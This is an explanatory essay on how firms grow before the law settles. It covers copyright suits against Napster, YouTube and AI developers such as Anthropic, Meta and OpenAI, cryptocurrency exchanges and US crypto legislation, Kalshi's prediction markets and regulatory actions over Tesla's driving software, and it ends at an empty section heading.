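Napster relied on parts of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that protect companies from liability for transmitting material or running search tools. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, rejected the transmission argument because songs went directly between users. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit left the remaining questions for trial but held that an injunction was justified in the meantime. It found that Napster's users were probably infringing, that Napster knew about specific files and helped people get them, and that it could have policed its index and blocked offenders. One of Napster's founders had written that the company should stay ignorant of users' names because they were exchanging pirated music.

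Patel's revised order required Napster to block the songs that record companies identified. Napster's filters missed too many, and the company shut down the service in July 2001. It filed for bankruptcy the following year. A court might analyze the case differently today, because the Supreme Court has since ruled on when the internet provider Cox is liable for its customers' infringement. Moreno (2026), in *IP Notebook*, reports that disputes over platforms' liability have continued since that decision.

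Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for more than $1 billion. It had sent about 100,000 removal notices on one day in February 2007, and YouTube took down nearly all of the clips by the next business day. Judge Louis Stanton ruled in 2010 that the safe harbor applied, because general knowledge that infringement was common did not disqualify YouTube. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in 2012 that the law required knowledge of specific clips, but it sent the case back because some emails suggested that employees had such knowledge. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in March 2014, reportedly without payment. YouTube grew throughout the seven-year case.

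Google's ownership gave YouTube time and money. When Google bought the company for $1.65 billion in shares, it set aside an eighth of them, worth about $200 million, partly to cover legal claims. YouTube also signed licenses with large record companies in 2006, and in 2007 it introduced Content ID, a system that recognizes copyrighted material in uploads. Copyright owners can use it to block a video or collect the advertising revenue. Rights holders who earned money from YouTube had a reason to want it to stay open. Viacom did not claim damages for the period after Content ID was in place.

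Napster also offered to pay the record companies $1 billion, but they refused. They could get the service shut down, so they had little reason to accept a promise from a startup with no revenue.

Napster had about 26 million users in early 2001, by one audience measure, but they had no influence over the judges. The company had asked the Ninth Circuit to let it pay royalties instead of closing, arguing that a shutdown would harm the public. The court refused to give it an "easy out". Napster also urged its users to lobby Congress, but they had much less to lose than New Yorkers who drove for Uber and faced a ban, because few depended on Napster for income and they could soon find free music through other programs.

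### What AI developers copy

In 2023 OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that it would be impossible to train leading AI models without copyrighted material. In the United States, developers maintain that fair use, an exception to copyright, already allows such training, and that they therefore have no need to change the law. But no agency can approve a fair use beforehand. A judge decides only after someone has copied a work and the owner has sued, so a developer that relied on fair use had to copy first. American judges first ruled on chatbot training in June 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT became available.

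Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, and Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, details how the company copied books. In early 2021, a co-founder downloaded 196,640 pirated books. The company downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June and at least two million from another pirate collection a year later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully.

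Anthropic later became uneasy about the pirated books. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, who asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. The company then bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. It kept both the scans and the pirated files in a permanent library, from which engineers chose books for training.

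For each chosen book, Anthropic made a working copy, then a cleaned copy without page numbers or repeated headers. Software converted that text into tokens (numbers that stand for short pieces of words) and copied it repeatedly during training. The authors also claimed that each finished model contained compressed copies of the books, which Alsup accepted for the sake of argument.

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use:

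- Purpose and character: commercial copying is harder to defend, but copying is easier to defend if it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose.
- Nature of the work: novels get more protection than factual writing.
- Amount taken: developers usually copy whole works, so they must show that their purpose requires it.
- Market effect: the judge considers whether the use harms sales of the original or a market for licenses.

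### How judges have applied fair use

Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) reports that he compared the training to a person reading to learn to write. Part of his reasoning was that the authors did not claim Claude had given users copies of their books. He held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each digital file only replaced the paper copy.

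Alsup treated building the pirated library as a separate use that was not transformative, because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. He also found that the pirated copies displaced sales, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) contrasts the case with Google's book-scanning project, which Google successfully defended but which used authorized copies from libraries. Alsup doubted that piracy could be excused even if a developer used the files for training and immediately deleted them, but he did not rest his decision on that point, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025).

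Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but disagreed with Alsup about market harm. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria found the training highly transformative, and tests showed that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books. He thought a stronger case could succeed on "market dilution", the theory that a model can produce so many competing works that human authors sell fewer of their own, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little effort.

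On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The startup Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for court decisions to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Ross then obtained about 25,000 training memos from a contractor that had drawn on headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors.

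The court held that this was not fair use because Ross and Westlaw had the same purpose, and Ross could have trained on the court decisions themselves, which are free to copy. The judges wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. They also counted against Ross the harm to an emerging market for headnotes as training data. The law firm Kilpatrick notes that Alsup, by contrast, had held that authors have no right to a market for training licenses.

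The ruling may not help authors and newspapers much. Ross's tool returned existing passages and could not write new text, and the court explicitly left generative AI for other cases, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes. The trial judge in *Ross* had also found fair use difficult to decide. He left it to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind in 2025, according to the law firm Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement* (2025).

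### Is a trained model a copy?

In November 2025, German and British judges reached opposite answers within a week of each other on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. A Munich court held that the model itself contained unlawful copies of the lyrics. European law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner objects, but the court held that this exception did not cover lyrics the model had memorized. It ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages, and refused to give it six months to adjust. The ruling was open to appeal.

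The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that Stability had in effect imported an unlawful copy by supplying the model there. The judge rejected this argument, holding that a model that does not store the pictures is not a copy of them. She later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point. Getty also won a small part of its trademark claim over watermarks.

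ChatGPT's ability to recite the lyrics explains part of the difference. But *Getty* also suggests that a developer may avoid a country's copyright law by training elsewhere. Canadian publishers may fare better, because Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected OpenAI's argument that their lawsuit belonged in the United States on November 13, 2026, The Canadian Press reported in Head Topics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*.

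### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over its pirated library. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had downloaded from the two largest pirate collections, provided the owners had registered them in time. On August 11 he refused to pause the case for an appeal (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Stay*, 2025). Anthropic agreed to settle the same month.

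The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, approves the $1.5 billion settlement, which covers 482,460 books at about $3,109 each. Lawyers' fees of $101.6 million and roughly $15 million in administrative costs reduce that to about $2,870 per book, which authors often share with their publishers. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books by April. About 350 valid opt-outs covered another 1,802 books, and some of those owners have filed their own lawsuits.

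Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work and $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. Its $1.5 billion settlement was about four times the minimum total and 2 percent of the maximum. *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions, but that would require many more books than the final list contained. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so the settlement works out at about $210 per pirated file. The final list left out duplicates and books that did not qualify, often because nobody had registered them in time.

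The settlement looks affordable next to the price of a license. In 2024, HarperCollins reportedly licensed some of its books to a technology company for three years at $5,000 each. Anthropic paid less per book, and only for books whose owners qualified. But the settlement covers copying for training only up to August 25, 2025, and gives Anthropic no license after that. Owners can still sue over anything Claude writes. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*).

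Anthropic could pay the settlement because investors had kept funding it. It announced $13 billion in new investment in September 2025, a few days before disclosing the settlement's size. A smaller developer with the same seven million files would probably have gone bankrupt.

### Should developers have to pay?

Rights holders argue that developers copy books and articles because of how well people wrote them. Alsup's own findings support this: Anthropic particularly valued well-written books, and without them it would have had to spend more on things like staff writers and computing power. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, so it is hard to see why they should get writing free. A reader who learns from a novel normally buys or borrows it and can write only so many books in a lifetime, whereas a model can produce unlimited substitutes, which may weaken the incentive to write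 that copyright exists to protect. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, similarly accuses them of using its investment in journalism to build substitutes for it, as Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* reports.

Developers answer that copyright has never covered facts, ideas or style, so if a model learns patterns from a text without reproducing it, the author has lost nothing that the law protects. Courts have let companies copy entire works to build book-search and plagiarism-detection tools on similar grounds. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), a law professor's filing in the OpenAI litigation, supports this position and argues that licensing "at internet scale is impossible". A web page may have no identifiable owner, and even at $1 a page, a billion pages would cost $1 billion, plus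 the cost of negotiating. A license requirement could leave AI development to a few rich companies. Sag also considers market dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address.

The objection about scale is strong for ordinary web pages but much weaker for books and newspapers, since a few publishers control large catalogs and some have already sold licenses. Sales figures could help resolve the argument about dilution. If dilution is a serious problem, sales should fall most for the kinds of writing that models imitate well, such as formulaic fiction or routine news. A court would need those figures, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not provide them.

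### The position in December 2026

No federal appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The most important pending case combines lawsuits by the New York Times, other publishers and many authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for a separate award, the ordinary minimum in statutory damages would total $8.1 billion.

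The federal government now supports OpenAI's position, but OpenAI has not yet persuaded a court. On September 1 the Justice Department filed a brief calling AI training "extraordinarily" transformative and warning that limits on it could harm national security. The brief is only advisory, according to *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ross had also made a national-security argument, telling the Third Circuit in March that the government relied heavily on AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), but it lost.

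Rights holders continue to open new disputes. Nearly 400 news publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight more AI copyright lawsuits filed in November. On December 4, a federal appeals court in New York revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). Such claims have their own minimum damages of $2,500 per violation and do not require the owner to have registered the work.

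Legislators have been cautious. In December 2024, Britain's government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner objected. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and in 2025 Parliament told the government to study the question further instead of creating the exception. Harfield reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia, and Canada's government has announced no plan to update its copyright law. Uber's opponents were taxi companies, which had few admirers. Authors and musicians are more difficult opponents because they are often popular and good at attracting publicity.

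### What has become hard to undo

A court can order a developer to delete a library of books, but removing one book's effect from a trained model is much harder. Engineers may have to retrain the model without that book, and by then users may have built their work around the old version. Anthropic's settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

American law lets a judge order the destruction of unlawful copies. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model itself could count as such a copy, while the London judge's reasoning would limit the order to the training files. A court also has a milder option, because developers can add filters that stop a chatbot from reciting a text.

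Licenses are also hard to undo, and signing one voluntarily can weaken a developer's fair use defense. The license gives publishers evidence that a market for training data exists, and the Third Circuit treated harm to such a market as a reason to reject fair use. Sag responds that companies often buy licenses for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit, so a license doesn't prove that they needed permission. If developers win, publishers could still charge for new articles and reliable access, but they would probably get less for old articles.

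Developers may also come to treat settlements as an ordinary business cost. A developer that expects to pay about $3,000 per pirated book several years later can weigh that against the value of launching early. The calculation is risky because a jury could award much more and the next plaintiffs may demand more. Thubron reports that music publishers are seeking about $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 works, which is roughly the maximum damages for each work.

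### Why some bets survive

The remedies available to rights holders largely determined Napster's and Anthropic's bargaining power when they offered to pay. Record companies could get an injunction to stop Napster's service, so they refused its $1 billion offer. Authors suing Anthropic could win damages for the pirated library, but Judge Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, so the two sides were negotiating over a price. Injunctions have also become harder to get since 2001, when judges generally presumed that copyright infringement caused harm that money could not repair. Since a 2006 Supreme Court patent ruling, copyright owners have usually had to prove such harm.

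YouTube and Anthropic also had enough time to become rich or find a rich buyer. YouTube found a buyer within two years of its launch, and Anthropic settled more than four years after its first pirated download. Delay did not help Ross. Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020, and the lawsuit made it difficult to raise money, so Ross closed early the next year, long before any judge had ruled on fair use.

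OpenAI can probably afford a very large settlement, so the greater danger is a court order against its models. In its original complaint, the New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of every model that incorporates its articles.

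## How did cryptocurrency firms come to have laws written for them?

Cryptocurrency firms grew while American agencies disagreed about who should regulate them, then spent heavily on elections to get rules that suited them. A cryptocurrency is a digital asset that people transfer through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Most people buy one through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and usually holds their assets. In July 2025 Congress passed a law for one kind of cryptocurrency, the stablecoin, which its issuer tries to keep worth one dollar. A broader bill covering exchanges and other cryptocurrencies failed in the Senate in September 2026.

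### Currency, commodity or security?

People can spend bitcoin like money or hold it like gold, and they often buy newer tokens in the hope that the developers will make them valuable. Each use gave a different agency a claim to authority over them. In 2013 the Treasury's financial-crimes office told exchanges that they were money transmitters, which must register and watch for money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) declared bitcoin a commodity in 2015. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company shares, argued that many tokens were securities. It relied on a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which a token is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

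The CFTC supervises futures, but when people buy and sell the commodity itself, it can do little more than pursue fraud and manipulation. An exchange that listed only commodities therefore had no full federal supervisor, but listing even one security required it to register with the SEC. Exchanges could not always tell whether a token was a security, because the 1946 test depends on how the token is sold and what its buyers expect.

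Barry and Pollman quote Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who in 2013 recalled a lawyer's advice about bitcoin. The lawyer thought it good news that bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security at once, because regulators would fight over it. The investors' job was to "sneak through the fight", and they had years to do it. The SEC and CFTC did not publish a joint list until March 2026, when they classified 18 assets as commodities, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026); thousands of other tokens are not on the list.

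### Binance

Changpeng Zhao started the exchange Binance in China in 2017, and by early 2018 it was the largest exchange by trading volume. China ordered exchanges to close in September 2017, so the company moved to Japan and later said it was setting up in Malta. Malta's regulator announced in 2020 that it had not authorized Binance. Zhao said for years that the company had no headquarters in the usual sense.

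In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, and violating sanctions. It admitted seeking American customers while knowing this required it to register. In 2019 it announced it would block them, but it helped its most valuable American customers hide their location. Its systems also matched Americans with users in Iran, in trades worth about $898 million. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told employees that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission, almost word for word the maxim Barry and Pollman attribute to regulatory entrepreneurs.

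Binance paid a penalty of $4.3 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. As part of the settlement, the CFTC made it give up $1.35 billion in improperly earned fees, so the total penalty was about three times those fees. But Binance kept the growth it had achieved while operating without a license, and it remained the largest exchange.

Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain the anti-money-laundering program, resigned and paid a $50 million fine. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The White House blamed the prosecution on the previous administration's hostility to cryptocurrency. Critics pointed out that earlier that year an Abu Dhabi fund had invested $2 billion in Binance using a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, the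 Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

Binance is an awkward example of regulatory entrepreneurship because it hid its dealings with American customers, which is closer to what Wu calls evasion. A firm can't easily ask its users to petition Congress while it is helping them hide that they live in the United States.

Binance has since gained a legal home in Abu Dhabi, whose financial regulator licensed it in December 2025. It has 335 million registered users and holds $162.8 billion in customer assets, according to The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea* (2026). In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion, roughly 4 percent of those assets, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance stopped deposits and withdrawals. While withdrawals were closed, customers had a claim on the company instead of coins they controlled, according to The National's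 *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Binance later resumed deposits and promised to cover all losses from its insurance fund and reserves, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

### Coinbase and FTX

Coinbase, founded in San Francisco in 2012, collected state money-transmitter licenses and went public in 2021. It later cited the SEC's review of its prospectus in its defense, but such a review covers a company's disclosures, not whether its business is legal. In 2022 Coinbase formally asked the SEC to write rules for digital assets. The SEC instead sued it in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, alleging that at least 13 of the tokens it listed were securities.

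A federal judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead in March 2024. Coinbase kept operating, and in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, the SEC dropped the case permanently without a fine. The court never made a final ruling on whether the tokens were securities. Delay helped Coinbase much as it helped Uber, except that Coinbase benefited from the arrival of new officials who agreed with it.

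FTX, an exchange run from the Bahamas, relied on conventional lobbying. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified before Congress and supported a Senate bill that would have put the CFTC in charge of ordinary trading in digital commodities. He and his colleagues gave tens of millions of dollars to politicians of both parties. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of it to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. FTX went bankrupt owing money to about a million customers, so it could not use them as a political constituency. The bill never got a vote, and a judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

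### Did the threat of prison deter anyone?

Barry and Pollman had cited the offense of unlicensed money transfer when they predicted that prison terms deter founders. Binance committed that offense. It was already a federal felony with a maximum sentence of five years when Zhao started the company, so the existence of the law did not stop him.

It may still have influenced Zhao's approach. Binance stayed abroad and publicly claimed to exclude Americans, while Coinbase, whose founders lived in California, applied for licenses. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and came to Seattle voluntarily to plead guilty. Founders presumably care about how likely they are to go to prison and for how long, and Zhao could reasonably have thought that he was unlikely to go to prison and that any sentence would be short.

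The two founders of Samourai Wallet, software that concealed the source of bitcoin payments, fared worse. In November 2025 they received prison sentences of five and four years for conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors said the founders had courted criminals as customers, which helps to explain the harsher outcome, but the two also had far less money and political support than Binance. Bankman-Fried's much longer sentence is a poor test of the prediction, because he was convicted of stealing from customers, which would be a crime under any licensing regime.

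A few cases can't show whether the prediction is right, since nobody knows how many people decided against starting an exchange because they feared prison. It seems most plausible for founders who live in the country whose law they are breaking. Zhao's pardon weakens it, at least for founders who expect the White House to be friendly to their industry if they need a pardon.

### Fairshake

Cryptocurrency firms had fewer users to mobilize than Uber. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, only 7 percent of American adults said they had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year. Coinbase started a campaign group for owners, Stand With Crypto, but the industry relied mainly on money for political influence.

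Most of the industry's election spending went through Fairshake, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main funders are Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional elections. They spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of large companies, in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. They also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. Their advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

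Porter and Brown both lost, and nearly all the candidates Fairshake supported won. But many of those candidates had safe seats, and Brown was running in a state that Trump won by 11 points. The spending may have had more effect on politicians who had not been targeted but thought they could be.

In 2026 industry committees spent over $176 million on more than 100 races, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). When Brown ran for the Senate again, the committees spent $64 million to stop him, including $56.5 million from Fairshake. That is about $31 for every vote his opponent, Jon Husted, received, but Brown won by about four points. Fairshake had more success in Nebraska, where it spent $14.1 million to help re-elect Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee. But Democrats took both chambers of Congress.

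### The GENIUS Act

The industry's clearest legislative victory came between those two elections. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, its law on stablecoins, with votes from both parties, and Trump signed it on July 18, 2025. The act takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest. Its main requirements are:

- Reserves: for every dollar of stablecoins, an issuer must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or short-term Treasury debt.
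- Licensing: an issuer must be a subsidiary of a bank or have federal or state approval. State supervision alone is normally enough only for issuers with up to $10 billion in coins.
- Disclosure: an issuer must publish the contents of its reserves every month. An accounting firm must examine the report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it.

Issuers must also follow money-laundering rules and be able to freeze coins when the law requires it. Under the act, approved stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities for the purposes of federal law, which settles the legal question Coinbase faced, but only for those coins.

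Circle, the American issuer of the second-largest stablecoin, clearly benefited because it already kept similar reserves and could now present its coin as federally approved. Coinbase also benefited because it shares the income from Circle's reserves. Tether, the largest issuer, operates from abroad. American exchanges must stop offering its main coin in July 2028 unless Tether qualifies under the act's rules for foreign issuers. Tether has announced a separate coin for the American market.

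Customers get safer reserves and priority over other creditors if an issuer fails, but no federal deposit insurance. The issuer also may not pay them interest. Reserves of $100 billion earn $4 billion a year at an interest rate of 4 percent, and that money goes to the issuer and its partners. Banks wanted this ban because they feared losing deposits to stablecoins. But the act did not clearly stop exchanges from paying their customers rewards for holding the coins, and banks have since been trying to get those rewards banned too.

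### The Clarity Act

The wider bill, the Clarity Act, would make the CFTC the main supervisor of exchanges for digital commodities and leave the SEC in charge of tokens that function as securities. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. The dispute over rewards reopened in the Senate. Coinbase withdrew its support while a ban on stablecoin yields was under consideration and backed the bill again after a compromise, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US Senate Banking Committee advances Clarity Act in 15-9 vote*. Bank groups remained opposed.

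The president's own business was a bigger obstacle. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* reports that Trump had disclosed $1.4 billion of cryptocurrency income for the previous year, and Democrats wanted stricter limits on officials profiting from the industry. The White House would not accept a rule aimed at the president. On September 15, 2026, the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Every Democrat voted against it, including Gallego, who had benefited from Fairshake's money and supported the bill in committee. The industry's closeness to Trump had brought it sympathetic regulators, but it also lost the industry Democratic votes it needed for a permanent law.

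The bill will die on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate revives it first. Relying on unnamed industry sources, Zimmerman (2026) reports in *House Democrats Eye Their Own Crypto Market Structure Bill* that House Democrats are discussing a version that would give the SEC a larger role. Two House Democrats said on December 1 that they expected a compromise to be possible in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026).

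Meanwhile, the SEC and CFTC are writing their own rules and granting exemptions, according to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026). A future administration could rewrite those rules without Congress, so most of the industry outside stablecoins still depends on who holds office.

### Prediction markets

Kalshi, an American company that lets people trade on the outcome of future events, has a federal license and is using it to challenge state gambling laws. A typical contract pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance of winning. Customers trade with one another and Kalshi charges a fee, whereas a bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets.

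The CFTC licensed Kalshi as an exchange in 2020, before it opened. CFTC rules let an exchange certify that a new contract is legal and list it almost immediately unless the agency objects. Kalshi began offering sports contracts this way in January 2025, including in states where it had no gambling license. It argues that the contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract that only the CFTC may regulate. If that is right, federal law preempts the state rules, and Kalshi can operate nationwide without persuading any legislature to change the law.

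Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can regulate Kalshi's contracts. In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey, holding that the CFTC had exclusive authority over them. On August 28 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada and described the contracts as sports gambling, whatever Kalshi called them, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. All three judges agreed. Scripps News' *States can regulate prediction markets as gambling, federal appeals court rules* reports that they also called it "disingenuous" of Kalshi to deny offering sports betting after using the phrase in its marketing.

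In November the Fourth Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that Maryland could enforce its betting laws against Kalshi. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* describes the three judges' separate opinions. One judge in the majority thought Kalshi's contracts were not swaps. The other held that even if they were, Congress had not clearly taken away the states' power over gambling. The dissenting judge agreed with Kalshi that the contracts were swaps.

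Kalshi had been selling sports contracts for about 19 months when it first lost in an appeals court, and by then customers were trading billions of dollars' worth of contracts a week. The Trump administration supports Kalshi, while 44 states have argued that the contracts are gambling. New Jersey's lawyers have said they plan to take their case to the Supreme Court. If the Court sides with the states, Kalshi would need a gambling license in each of them, and some, such as Utah, do not allow gambling at all.

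## What changes when the product can injure bystanders?

When a product can injure people who never chose to use it, its popularity is weaker evidence that the public gains from it. A Kalshi customer who makes a bad bet mostly loses their own money, but a driver who relies on faulty software can kill a pedestrian. Tesla, which fought dealer laws over how it sold its cars, has released driving software on American roads since 2015 without needing a regulator's approval, though in Europe it needed approval first.

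### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Most legal disputes concern the levels in between:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla's Autopilot, meant mainly for highways, and its Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets, are both Level 2.
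- Level 3: the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Mercedes has offered such a system in Germany since 2022, but only below 60 km/h on mapped highways, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026).
- Level 4: the car drives itself within a limited area and needs nobody ready to take over. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, work this way.

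A car's automation level depends on what the manufacturer expects of the driver, so a very capable system is still Level 2 if someone has to supervise it. California requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 and above but not at Level 2.

### Self-certification and prior approval

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect. No federal standard specifies how software like Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) must drive, so Tesla could send it to customers' cars over the internet without changing any law.

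In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before anyone may use it on the road, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that the authority also tests each software update and can refuse it.

### Investigations and recalls

Tesla gave FSD to a small group of owners in October 2020 and opened it to all North American buyers in November 2022. These were the main federal actions that followed:

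| Date | Action | Cars | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Autopilot investigation | 765,000 | Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles |
| February 2023 | FSD recall | 363,000 | Running stop signs and other unsafe driving at intersections |
| December 2023 | Autopilot recall | 2.0 million | Weak checks on drivers' attention |
| April 2024 | Investigation of the December recall | 2.0 million | Crashes after the update |
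| October 2024 | FSD investigation | 2.4 million | Four crashes in poor visibility, one fatal |
| October 2025 | FSD investigation | 2.9 million | Red lights and wrong-way driving |

The last investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Tesla carried out both 2023 recalls through software updates, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The February update changed how FSD behaved at intersections, and the December one added more prominent warnings for inattentive drivers. Such a recall costs a company little and leaves its product on the road. Tesla had recalled far fewer cars over FSD in 2021 and 2022.

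NHTSA still doubts that the December update was enough. In September 2026, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep, a congressman asked the agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring worked (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

### The Benavides verdict and the marketing case

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

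Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

Tesla's allies have also tried to change the liability rules. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026), citing Electrek, reports that one of Tesla's Florida lobbying firms had recently taken up the issue.

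California's Department of Motor Vehicles pursued Tesla over its marketing of Autopilot. In December 2025 a judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The state gave Tesla time to comply, and the company dropped the Autopilot name. It still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to stol.it's *Tesla verabschiedet sich in Europa vom Namen „Full Self-Driving“*. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising nationally, had taken no enforcement action against Tesla by May 2026.

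### Tesla's robotaxis

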